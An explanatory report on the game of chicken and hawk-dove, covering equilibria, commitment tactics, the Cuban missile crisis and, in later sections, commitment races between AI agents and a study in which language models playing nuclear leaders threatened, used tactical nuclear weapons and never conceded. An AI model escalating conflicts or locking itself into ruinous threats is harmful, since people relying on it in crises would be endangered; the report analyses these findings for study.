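# The game of chicken and hawk-dove: brinkmanship and the value of commitment

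## The payoffs of chicken and its three equilibria

Chicken is a game for two players in which each wants the other to yield and both fare worst if neither does. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve is the "chicken", or coward. Political scientists and economists use the game to model confrontation. Biologists call it hawk-dove, after two ways an animal can behave in a contest. A third version, snowdrift, is named after a story about two stranded motorists.

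In 1959 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, compared the nuclear policy of East and West to the game of chicken. Two fast cars start from opposite ends of a long straight road, each with the wheels of one side on a white line down the middle. Whoever leaves the line first hears the other shout "Chicken!" and becomes an object of contempt. Russell likened this to "brinkmanship", the policy he attributed to John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state. Each side credited its own statesmen with wisdom and courage and found only the other side's reprehensible. Russell called that absurd because both were to blame for playing at all. He thought the game might go well a few times, but sooner or later leaders would dread losing face more than annihilation, and neither would swerve.

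The economist Thomas Schelling took up the analogy in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and found the staged dare less instructive than everyday contests in which drivers crowd one another on a highway or edge into an intersection. Those drivers want the road as well as the glory, and they can press harder or ease off during the contest. Schelling also cites the chariot race in the *Iliad*, in which Antilochus drives up beside Menelaus where the track narrows, and Menelaus, fearing a collision, holds back his horses.

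Schelling also thought it mattered how the players got into the game. A rival may challenge a government on purpose to show superior nerve, in which case a public refusal already counts as yielding. Or events may push both governments into a contest neither sought, which gives them good reason to find ways to limit the danger. This weakens Russell's verdict that "both are to blame" without overturning it, because the verdict fits two drivers who agreed to meet much better than it fits a driver who finds someone else's car in the lane.

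Ken Coates, in a foreword to a later edition of Russell's book, pointed out that the image is also limited to two cars. France built its bomb after a quarrel inside the Western alliance, and China built one amid a dispute with its Soviet ally, so the nuclear powers soon no longer formed two sides. The basic model of chicken has the same limit because it has only two players.

### The payoffs

Each player can yield or stand firm, which makes four possible outcomes. A player gets T for standing firm while the other yields, R when both yield, S for yielding alone, and P when both stand firm. The game is chicken whenever T > R > S > P. For example, Robert Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) uses T = 7, R = 6, S = 2 and P = 0. In each cell the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

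| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A stands firm | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If B yields, A gets 7 by standing firm and 6 by yielding, so A should stand firm. If B stands firm, A gets 2 by yielding and 0 by standing firm, so A should yield. A's best reply is the opposite of what B does, and the same holds for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Two cells of the table qualify, those in which one player stands firm and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. Both players yielding, for 6 each, is not an equilibrium, because either could get 7 by standing firm instead. The crash, where both stand firm and get 0, is not one either, because either could get 2 by yielding.

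### The mixed equilibrium

The third equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each player chooses between the two actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose B stands firm with probability p. A then expects (1 − p)R + pS from yielding and (1 − p)T + pP from standing firm. If one of these were larger, A would simply take that action every time. A is willing to randomise only when they are equal, that is, when

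(1 − p)(T − R) = p(S − P).

On the left is the gain from standing firm against someone who yields, weighted by how often that happens; on the right is the gain from yielding to someone who stands firm. Solving for p gives

p = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

With Aumann's numbers this is 1 / (1 + 2), or 1/3. By symmetry, A must also stand firm a third of the time. Both stand firm, and crash, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Both yield with probability 4/9, and exactly one yields with probability 4/9. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 14/3, or about 4.67. This is more than the 2 a player gets by yielding when the other stands firm, but well below the 6 each would get if both could be trusted to yield.

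Chicken has no fourth equilibrium. If either player chooses one action for certain, the other's best reply is the opposite action, so the only equilibria of this kind are the two in which one player swerves and the other goes straight. If both randomise, only one value of p makes each player indifferent between the two actions.

In Aumann's reading, each player makes a definite choice, and the probability describes how unsure the other player is about it. This seems more natural than supposing that a head of government rolls dice over a war. A p of 1/3 then means that A thinks B has a one-third chance of standing firm. A is indifferent only at exactly that probability. If A thinks it is 30 percent, standing firm is strictly better, and if A thinks it is 35 percent, yielding is.

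The order of the four payoffs is enough to determine the two lopsided equilibria, but the mixed one depends on their sizes. If the crash is a catastrophe, with P at −1000 instead of 0, S − P rises from 2 to 1002 and each player's chance of standing firm drops to 1/1003. The chance of a crash is that figure squared, about one in a million. Each player's expected payoff rises from 4.67 to just under 6, because a crash is now so much worse that both yield nearly every time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems built on such games, describes the mixed equilibrium of chicken as "dominated by the catastrophic cost of mutual escalation". This is true of the odds of standing firm, which the severity of a crash pushes close to zero, but crashes then become so rare that they take only about a thousandth of a point off the expected payoff.

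That result is less reassuring when only one side has more to fear. Suppose the crash payoff P is −1000 for A and still 0 for B. In the mixed equilibrium, each player's odds have to keep the other player indifferent. A's odds therefore depend on B's payoffs, which have not changed, so A still stands firm a third of the time, while B's chance of standing firm drops to 1/1003. B has less to lose but almost always gives way, and A, who has more to fear, gets nearly 6 against B's 4.67. Few people would expect a real confrontation to go like that. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the players already expect these odds from each other and gives no reason to think that two opponents would come to do so. The two lopsided equilibria still give 7 to one player and 2 to the other, however bad the crash.

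### Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

People often confuse chicken with two other two-by-two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept quiet than if both informed. In the trust dilemma, also called the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each is tempted to go after a hare if the other might wander off. Keeping quiet and hunting the stag correspond to yielding in chicken. Chicken differs from both games in a player's best reply when the other side stands firm.

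| Game | T | R | S | P | Best reply to a firm opponent | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | Yield | One yields, the other stands firm |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 | Stand firm | Both stand firm |
| Trust dilemma | 6 | 7 | 0 | 2 | Stand firm | Both yield, or both stand firm |

Exchanging the two lowest payoffs, S and P, turns chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging T and R as well produces a trust dilemma. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes chicken as greed without fear. Greed is the wish to take advantage of someone who yields, which arises when T exceeds R. Fear is the wish not to be caught yielding alone, which arises when P exceeds S. Chicken has no fear because yielding alone is better than a crash. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, and the trust dilemma has only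 fear.

This difference determines whether toughness helps. In chicken, a player who is certain to stand firm gives the other side a reason to back down. In a trust dilemma, the same certainty gives the other side a reason to stand firm too, and both get 2 instead of 7. In a prisoner's dilemma, it gains nothing because the other side would stand firm anyway. Mistaking one game for another can therefore lead to a worse outcome. For example, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligent AI is a trust dilemma that people mistake for a prisoner's dilemma. If so, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does, and a show of resolve by one would encourage the other to race.

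Payoffs can also change during the game. Russell's forecast that leaders would come to dread humiliation more than annihilation implies that S would fall below P. The game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, in which standing firm is the best choice whatever the other side does and a collision is the only equilibrium.

### Hawk-dove and snowdrift

Biologists came to the game by asking why males of many species fight over mates and territory without using their most dangerous weapons. Snakes, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) simulated contests between five fighting strategies, with two thousand contests for each pairing. "Hawk" always attacks in earnest until it is injured or its opponent leaves. "Mouse" never attacks in earnest and runs as soon as its opponent turns dangerous. A win earned 60 points, a serious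 injury subtracted 100, and a short contest added up to 20. On average, a Hawk scored 80 against a Mouse, two Mice scored 29 each, a Mouse scored 19.5 against a Hawk, and two Hawks scored −19.5 each. These averages follow chicken's payoff order, T > R > S > P.

Later writers replaced the Mouse with a "Dove" and the simulation with a small table. Two animals contest a prize worth V, and an injured animal loses C. Two Doves share the prize, for V/2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of V and leaves the Dove with 0. Two Hawks fight until one is hurt, so each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, which averages (V − C)/2. If C > V, that average is negative, so the best reply to a Hawk is to play Dove, and the game is chicken. The formula for the probability of playing Hawk in the mixed equilibrium then simplifies to V/C, which rises as the prize grows relative to the injury. If V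 > C, a Hawk fighting another Hawk averages more than the 0 a Dove would get. Playing Hawk is then best against either opponent, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, describes the snowdrift game, which involves no fight. Two drivers are caught in a blizzard on either side of a drift. Clearing the road is worth b to each of them and takes effort c, with b > c. If both dig, they split the work and get b − c/2 each. If only one digs, the digger gets b − c and the driver who stays in the car gets b. If neither digs, both stay stuck and get 0. Digging corresponds to yielding, and staying in the car to standing firm.

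| Game | T | R | S | P | Chance of standing firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-dove | V | V/2 | 0 | (V − C)/2 | V/C |
| With V = 2, C = 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1/3 |
| Snowdrift | b | b − c/2 | b − c | 0 | c/(2b − c) |
| With b = 4, c = 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |

Adding 2 to every hawk-dove payoff in the numerical rows produces the snowdrift payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change which choice is best, so the two games are strategically the same. Hauert gives the general conversion, b = (V + C)/2 and c = V. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, note that snowdrift becomes a prisoner's dilemma once c is greater than b but less than 2b. Digging alone would then take more effort than the open road is worth, so a lone digger would do better to stay in the car, even though two people sharing the work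 would still come out ahead.

The stories do differ in which choice seems admirable. Nobody thinks well of a driver who sits in a warm car while a stranger shovels, yet the same refusal to yield passes for courage on Russell's white line. Yielding can therefore seem cowardly in one story and public-spirited in another, though the payoffs don't reflect this difference.

### Which side yields

In all three stories, if one side is going to stand firm, the other should give way. The payoffs don't determine which side should stand firm, because A and B are in identical positions and any argument for A doing so applies equally to B. If both act on such an argument, they crash, and if both reason the other way and yield, each will wish it had stood firm.

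Aumann regards this as a difficulty for the idea of equilibrium itself. A has reason to play its part in an equilibrium only if it believes B will play the matching part, and B's reason depends in turn on what it believes about A. He remarks that many people will see this as a circular argument, and the puzzle is worse when a game has several equilibria. In chicken the players also disagree about which equilibrium they want, since winning is worth 5 points more than losing. Only the mixed equilibrium treats them alike, but it leads to a crash one time in nine. To do better, the players need something that isn't in the payoff table, such as a chance for one of them to move first or a difference between them that both can see.

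## Binding oneself first: the discarded steering wheel and commitment races

The best-known way to win at chicken is to throw away the steering wheel. Suppose A pulls off the wheel in full view of B and throws it out of the window. A can no longer swerve, so B gets 2 by yielding and 0 by standing firm. B therefore yields, and A gets 7.

By giving up the option of swerving, A has turned a simultaneous choice into a sequence. Each driver previously had to choose without knowing what the other would do. B now chooses knowing that A can't swerve, so B can't wait for A to do so. Miller (2005), in *Bargaining Tactics*, describes such a commitment as leaving the other side with the "last clear chance" to avoid the disaster.

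Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, analyzes a similar game in which one side can first burn the bridge behind it. The payoffs are 1 for winning, 0 for mutual restraint, −1 for backing down and −5 for disaster. Without the bridge-burning, each side escalates a fifth of the time in the mixed equilibrium and has an expected payoff of −0.2. Burning the bridge raises the bridge-burner's payoff to 1. It also helps that side if it would otherwise have backed down in equilibrium, and makes no difference if it would have won anyway.

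This works only if the step is irreversible and the rival sees it in time. A driver with a spare wheel under the seat can still swerve, and a rival who suspects this may keep going. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country, but an attack begins before the Soviets have told the Americans about it.

Even a visible commitment fails if the other side doesn't believe it. Slantchev gives the example of an American president who says Congress would never ratify a further concession. A leader used to totalitarian government may take this for an excuse. But the constraint is real, so talks that could have succeeded break down.

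Finally, the rival must still be able to yield. If B has already thrown out the steering wheel, A guarantees a crash by doing the same. This is why a general may burn the bridges behind his own army but should leave the enemy a way out. Slantchev points out that the Trojans in the *Iliad* make the mistake of repeatedly trying to burn the Greeks' ships, even though they want the Greeks to leave.

### Kahn and the rationality of irrationality

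The idea of throwing away the steering wheel more likely comes from Herman Kahn than from Thomas Schelling, whom writers often credit. One obituary, *Thomas Schelling, master of game theory, saved world from nuclear apocalypse* (2016), describes Schelling advising drivers to rip out the wheel and brandish it. Kahn was a physicist and nuclear strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the American military. In *On Escalation* (1965), he describes a "skillful" player who gets into the car drunk, puts on very dark glasses and throws the wheel out of the window once the car is at speed. He adds that the player has a problem if the opponent isn't watching, or tries the same thing.

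Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah cited Kahn for the tactic in their 1966 article on chicken. Kahn presents it as something teenagers did, so the image may be older than his book. Schelling had published the underlying reasoning in 1956. He asks who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. He also suggests, not very seriously, that the right of way belongs to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured. That driver has no reason to avoid an accident, and the other can't do the same because no company will now insure him.

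Unlike the missing wheel, the drink and the dark glasses leave the driver able to swerve but make it doubtful that he will. Kahn called such tactics the "rationality of irrationality". In a passage reprinted by the Hudson Institute, he defines them as situations with "a rational advantage to be gained from irrational conduct", or from the other side's expecting it. Miller's further examples are a child's deliberate temper tantrum and the shoe-thumping of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

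A player who feigns madness doesn't have to be very convincing. In the running example, B yields if the chance that A will stand firm seems higher than one in three. If B's payoff from a crash is −1,000, that threshold falls to one in 1,003. But Miller warns that the act is dangerous because it gives the other side a reason to strike first. If A looks out of control, B may try to stop A before the race begins.

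Kahn didn't recommend playing chicken as a habit. A July 1965 review of his book in The New York Review of Books quotes his warning that governments may discover only after war has begun that they cannot both hold "incompatible positions". Rapoport remained concerned and published a critique, *Chicken a la Kahn* (1965), which the National War College reprinted for its courses.

### Schelling's account of commitment

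Schelling's theory of commitment grew out of his work on foreign aid. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces the 1956 paper "An Essay on Bargaining" to his years working on the Marshall Plan and reviewing aid proposals for the White House. The other side in these aid negotiations was usually an ally, but Schelling extended the argument to military conflict after a summer at RAND in 1957. The essay later became a chapter of his best-known book.

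In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying "I won't go higher" is not enough, because the seller knows the buyer would still gain by paying more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off than not buying it. He can show the seller the contract to prove that he would lose by going higher.

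The bet leaves the buyer free to pay more but makes doing so worse than walking away. A player in chicken can do the same by lowering their own payoff for yielding alone, S, below the payoff for a crash, P. Miller suggests bringing all one's friends to watch. In the running example, if the shame of swerving in front of them lowers A's S from 2 to −1, A would rather crash and get 0. A then does better by standing firm whatever B does, and B, knowing this, yields.

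Unlike a discarded wheel, a bet can be undone. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, pointing out that the third party will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. Schelling notes that bets with many people would be harder to undo, since the seller would have to find and pay them all.

To show the effect of easy commitment, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with those words wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If only some people are known to be bound by the words, they have an advantage over everyone else, whose final offers are seen as just more bargaining.

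Suppose the two have to bargain by post. An oath binds the signer at once, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Each may sign before hearing from the other, so that both are bound to incompatible terms, like two drivers who have both thrown away their steering wheels.

Being unreachable helps in this situation. Nobody can deter a person from signing an oath if that person gets no letters, so if the other side knows that the letters aren't getting through, it has to be the one to hold back. Ignorance of the other side's oaths can also help, but Schelling insists that the other side must know about the ignorance, since otherwise it has no reason to be careful.

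Few real negotiators can swear an unbreakable oath, but they have substitutes. One is to negotiate through an agent whose instructions can't be changed in time, such as a buyer's representative whose board won't meet again for months. An agent may also have different incentives from the person it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in future claims.

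Publicity is another way to bind oneself. If diplomats arrange for the press to accuse them of appeasement over every small concession, they make it impossible for themselves to concede. Union leaders can do something similar by persuading their members that anyone who settles for less than $2 an hour is incompetent. This tactic works only if the public can see both the opening demand and the final result. Two sides that both fear a deadlock may therefore agree to negotiate in secret.

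Having a reputation to protect helps the side with more negotiations to come. A union that deals with many plants can say that conceding at one would weaken its position at the others, while a company with one plant and one union can't. The company can respond by making the settlement harder to compare with the union's demand, for example by replacing part of the wage with benefits that are hard to convert into money. The union can then settle without visibly retreating, which also means that its original commitment was weaker than it looked.

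Reputation also makes it hard to stay out of the contest because, as Schelling remarked, anyone who publicly declines an invitation to play chicken has already played.

### A race to commit

If the first to commit wins, both sides want to be first. The following example is made up for this report. Before playing the running example, A and B each decide whether to try to commit. If only one tries, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If neither tries, they play the mixed equilibrium, worth 4.67 to each.

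If both players try to commit first, their commitments cross with probability x, as the letters did, and both get 0. Otherwise, the one who commits first gets 7 and the other gets 2. Each is equally likely to be first, so each has an expected payoff of 4.5(1 − x).

| | B holds back | B tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4.67, 4.67 | 2, 7 |
| A tries to commit | 7, 2 | 4.5(1 − x), 4.5(1 − x) |

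If the rival holds back, trying to commit first gives an expected payoff of 7 instead of 4.67. If the rival also tries, trying gives 4.5(1 − x), where x is the risk that the commitments cross, and holding back gives 2, so trying is better when x < 5/9. Below that threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both try although both would do better if neither did. Even with no risk of crossing, each expects 4.5 instead of 4.67, because they have lost the chance that both will yield.

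Above 5/9, the race to commit is itself a game of chicken, so the option of committing only moves the original problem of who yields to an earlier stage.

The race is most damaging around x = 5/9, where the equilibrium changes. Just below that value, both players still try to commit, their commitments cross more than half the time, and each expects barely more than 2, which the loser of an ordinary game of chicken gets for certain. Above it, the danger is great enough that players hold back some of the time in a new mixed equilibrium. If x is 0.8, each tries to commit about 68 percent of the time and expects about 2.85.

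### Commitment races between AI agents

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI agents could fall into such a race and commit themselves too early, with disastrous results. His argument is about "consequentialists" in a narrow sense, meaning agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how the available options came about. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats, however unjust, unless the damage to their reputation would outweigh the harm avoided.

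The more thoughtful of two such agents can lose. Suppose agent A thinks briefly about the game and commits, while agent B keeps thinking and works out what A has done. B now faces a driver with no steering wheel, and its best reply is to yield. B would have done better not to know about A's commitment. Binding oneself before learning what the other agent has done matters more in this race than committing earlier in time, and the longer an agent thinks, the more chances it has to find out. Schelling's bargainer who gets no letters benefits in the same way, because he can't learn what the other side has committed to.

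Thinking longer has benefits too, such as finding out which commitments are sensible. Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh these benefits against the advantage of moving early. As a group, they would gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may make their most important commitments when they know least.

In his main example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who tries to bully them, but they use different formulas for a fair division. One defines bullying as any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When the two systems meet years later, each finds the other's demand excessive, and their commitments lock them into war even though neither had set out to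 exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo argues that ruinous threats, though fairly rare in human society, might not be as rare among machines. People find it hard to bind themselves for life, he says, whereas an AI system might do it by changing its own code. In his view, it might also be harder to retaliate against, and less worried about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to commit to it. He thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't claim that disaster is likely.

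Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, replied that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments have this problem. Suppose two players have $10 to divide, and one demands $6 and will otherwise leave both with nothing. If the other player thinks $5 is fair, she can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then yields slightly less than $5 on average (5/6 × $6), which is less than a fair offer would have. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because the other player's policy doesn't depend on who committed first.

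In the running example, B could treat the 6 from mutual yielding as fair and yield to a committed A with a probability just under 6/7. A would then expect just under 6 from committing. If A commits anyway, B expects about 1.71 instead of the 2 from yielding every time, and both crash in about one case in seven. B gains from the policy only if it discourages enough attempts to make up for this loss. But the policy makes honest disagreement much less dangerous, because two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would fail to agree only some of the time.

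Kokotajlo agreed that an agent who reasons like this can escape the race, but said that it isn't a consequentialist in his sense. Once the other player has demanded $6, accepting brings $4 and refusing brings nothing, so an agent that looks only at consequences from that point on accepts. He worried that people may build AI systems that look only at consequences like this, because under standard accounts of rational choice, an agent should make the best reply to whatever it faces. A system might also get caught up in a race before it was sophisticated enough to adopt a better policy. Yudkowsky's reply therefore describes how a sensible agent would behave, but doesn't show that the first powerful agents will behave that way.

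### Delayed commitments and safe Pareto improvements

One proposed remedy, the Boomerang protocol, puts a delay between making a commitment and being bound by it. If two commitments clash, both sides find out while they can still withdraw. Suppose every clash in the made-up race sends A and B back to the original game, worth 4.67 to each. Both would still try to commit, but each would expect a payoff between 4.5 and 4.67 whatever the value of x, so the race would leave them only slightly worse off.

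But if A can still withdraw its commitment during the delay, B has less reason to yield. B can announce a rival commitment in that time, and the two then have to settle who withdraws, which is another game of chicken. The delay also has to apply to everyone, because an agent whose commitments bind at once would beat one that has to wait.

Safe Pareto improvements leave the commitments in place and make a clash less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves no side worse off than it would otherwise have been, whatever strategies they would have used. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on the idea. In one of its cases, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 percent of what they are dividing. Because the demands total 120 percent, the AIs end up in conflict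 by default.

Each AI could attach a condition to its demand in advance. If both have attached it and their demands clash, both will accept a fallback that is better for each than fighting. Neither has to lower its demand or agree on what would be fair. An AI that meets a rival without the condition is in the same position as before.

The improvement is safe only if the fallback doesn't make both sides more aggressive. In the made-up race, suppose x is 0.7 and a fallback gives each player 1 instead of 0 when their commitments cross. Without the fallback, the race is chicken, and in its mixed equilibrium each player tries to commit 78 percent of the time and has an expected payoff of 2.58. With the fallback, trying against a rival who also tries is worth 2.05, slightly more than the 2 from holding back. Both players therefore try every time, which lowers each one's expected payoff from 2.58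 to 2.05 even though crossed commitments are now less harmful.

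## Raising a shared risk: nuclear crises and AI development races

A driver can throw away a steering wheel, but a government can't easily give up the choice of whether to start a nuclear war. If it threatens war and its rival stands firm, it must still decide whether to destroy both countries, and by then backing down is the better option. The rival can work this out beforehand, so the threat isn't believable. However, a government can believably threaten to run some risk of nuclear war, because people often accept small chances of disaster to get things they want.

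Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". In *Arms and Influence*, he imagines two climbers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, which is frightening only because the stones there are loose and a gust of wind could make someone slip.

Schelling also invents a version of chess with a third possible result, a disaster that heavily penalizes both players. At first, the disaster happens as soon as a white knight and a black queen are both across the center line. Whoever crosses first is safe, because the other player would cause the disaster by following. Schelling then softens the rule so that, while both pieces are across the line, the referee rolls a die each turn and disaster happens only on a one. A player can now cross second and wait for the other to retreat.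 The chance of disaster is one in six on the first roll, and about 52 percent over four rolls.

### How much risk to bear

Suppose both players in chicken are already standing firm. A player who yields now gets S. A player who holds out gets P if the disaster comes first, which has probability r, and T if the rival gives way first. Holding out is better as long as

(1 − r)T + rP > S,

which means that r must be less than

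(T − S) / (T − P).

In the running example, this limit is 5/7, or about 71 percent. A player who knew that the rival would retreat after six rolls of Schelling's die would hold out, since the total risk is 67 percent. Seven rolls would be too many. If P is −1000, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent, and even one roll is far too dangerous.

The side with more to fear therefore gives way first, unlike in the mixed equilibrium. If A's crash payoff is −1000 and B's is 0, B can raise the risk of a crash to 1 percent, which A won't accept, though it hardly affects B.

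If both sides knew each other's limits, the one with the lower limit would yield at once and there would be no crisis. In practice, each has to guess the other's limit and can learn more about it by holding out. Only the risk still to come matters to the decision, so a player who has survived three rolls has no less reason to risk a fourth. Two players can therefore run a total risk that neither would have accepted at the start.

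### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, which was unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself but could lead to one if something went wrong. The danger had to be high enough to make Khrushchev remove the missiles and low enough for Kennedy to tolerate.

*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes how far both leaders lost control of that danger. The American navy mostly followed its standard blockade procedures, although the defense secretary had told it to be gentler. On October 27 a Soviet commander in Cuba interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended and shot down an American plane. The same day, the crew of a Soviet submarine considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the Americans didn't know was aboard.

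The model is a game of chicken with 13 steps, one for each day from October 16 to October 28. Each day, each side concedes or defies. A side's payoff is 1 if it wins, −1 if it loses, and −C if war breaks out, where C is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. Each side knows only its own C. If neither concedes, war breaks out with a probability that rises from 1 percent on the first day to 100 percent on the last, when American invasion plans would have gone ahead.

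Dixit and colleagues solve the game backwards from the last day. Suppose the rival will concede that day with probability q. A player who concedes expects −(1 − q), and one who defies expects q − (1 − q)C. Conceding is better if C is greater than 1/(1 − q). If q is one half, only players with a C above 2 should concede. On earlier days, defiance is less dangerous because war may not break out, and a player who survives can still concede the next day.

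The players with the most to fear concede first, so the opponents who remain are tougher each day. By the last two days, only those with a C below 1.8 remain, and those below 1 never concede because they prefer war to losing. The chance of a concession therefore falls sharply just as the chance of war is highest. Dixit and colleagues put the risk of disaster at nearly 50 percent on Saturday, October 27, and the cumulative risk over the whole crisis at nearly 60 percent.

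Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior adviser, and his immediate superiors put the odds between one in 1,000 and one in 100, because they didn't know how much control the leaders had lost. The model's agreement with Kennedy is not independent evidence, because its daily risks are guesses, partly chosen to match his estimates. Changing the maximum cost of war to anything between 5 and 20 made little difference, but that doesn't test the daily risks.

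The model also requires one side to lose outright. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles, but Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey within months, provided the Soviets kept that part secret. The secrecy made it easier for Kennedy to make a concession without seeming to yield.

### Where the loss of control comes from

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott argue that Schelling's theory neglects the choice to launch a nuclear weapon. A climber can slip by accident, but somebody has to choose to launch a weapon unless a machine does it automatically. An accident can make a crisis worse, but leaders still decide how to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis, American bombers flew past their usual turnaround points toward Soviet airspace without Kennedy's permission, and Khrushchev only protested.

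The political scientist Robert Powell had concluded from similar reasoning that if leaders are rational and remain in control, a limited strike stays limited and nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders can remain in control of their weapons without being in full control of themselves. They identify three sources of risk. A leader may overreact to an accident, lose self-control after a humiliation, or misread an unauthorized act by a subordinate or ally of the other side. Neither leader can be sure how the other will react, and this uncertainty puts pressure on both.

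This account explains how a threat can work even when all the machinery is still under control. It also implies that the risk is harder to manage, because a leader's temper could raise or lower the daily odds, which in the model of Dixit and colleagues are the same whoever is in charge. A government that humiliates its rival to show resolve may make the rival more likely to do something that neither side wants.

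### Language models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

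Payne also gave any nuclear action, even a warning, a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one. Only the side that took the action knew the escalation was unintended.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of them. At least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one, and accidents turned less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 into the other two. No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from symbolic gestures to surrender.

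Threats seldom made opponents yield. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of the 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, we will do that"). GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often didn't carry them out, so the figure mainly reflects one model's warnings. It also doesn't measure how often opponents would have de-escalated without a threat.

The rules help explain why the models were so willing to use nuclear weapons. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a side that attacked alone could win. Unlike in chicken, a side could therefore gain by standing firm even when its opponent also stood firm.

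Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually while showing restraint. In eight games with a fixed deadline, when the side holding more territory would win, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons every time and won six. A side that was behind at the deadline had no later turn to recover, so holding back meant accepting defeat.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object to treating such simulations as wargames. Militaries use wargames to study how people make decisions under pressure, but games between language models provide evidence only about language models. They also suggest that the models escalate because of their training data. Writers on nuclear strategy write much more about threats and resolve than about how to back down, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use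 nuclear weapons to deter their enemies.

The first objection is sound, and Payne largely agrees with it, but the behavior of language models matters in itself if governments consult them in a crisis. The training-text explanation is plausible but untested, and it can't be complete, because the same model, GPT-5.2, was restrained without a deadline and aggressive with one.

### Which game is an AI race?

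States racing to build powerful AI may also raise a shared risk, if a hurried project could produce a system that nobody can control. Whether such a race is a game of chicken depends on how much danger each racer adds.

In a made-up example, two states can each race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a joint pause 0.5 to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. A catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by K, and its probability is p if one side races and q if both do. The payoffs are therefore T = 1 − pK, R = 0.5, S = −pK and P = 0.5 − qK.

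| K | p | q | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 | Chicken |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.14 | Trust dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.975 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0.3 | Prisoner's dilemma |

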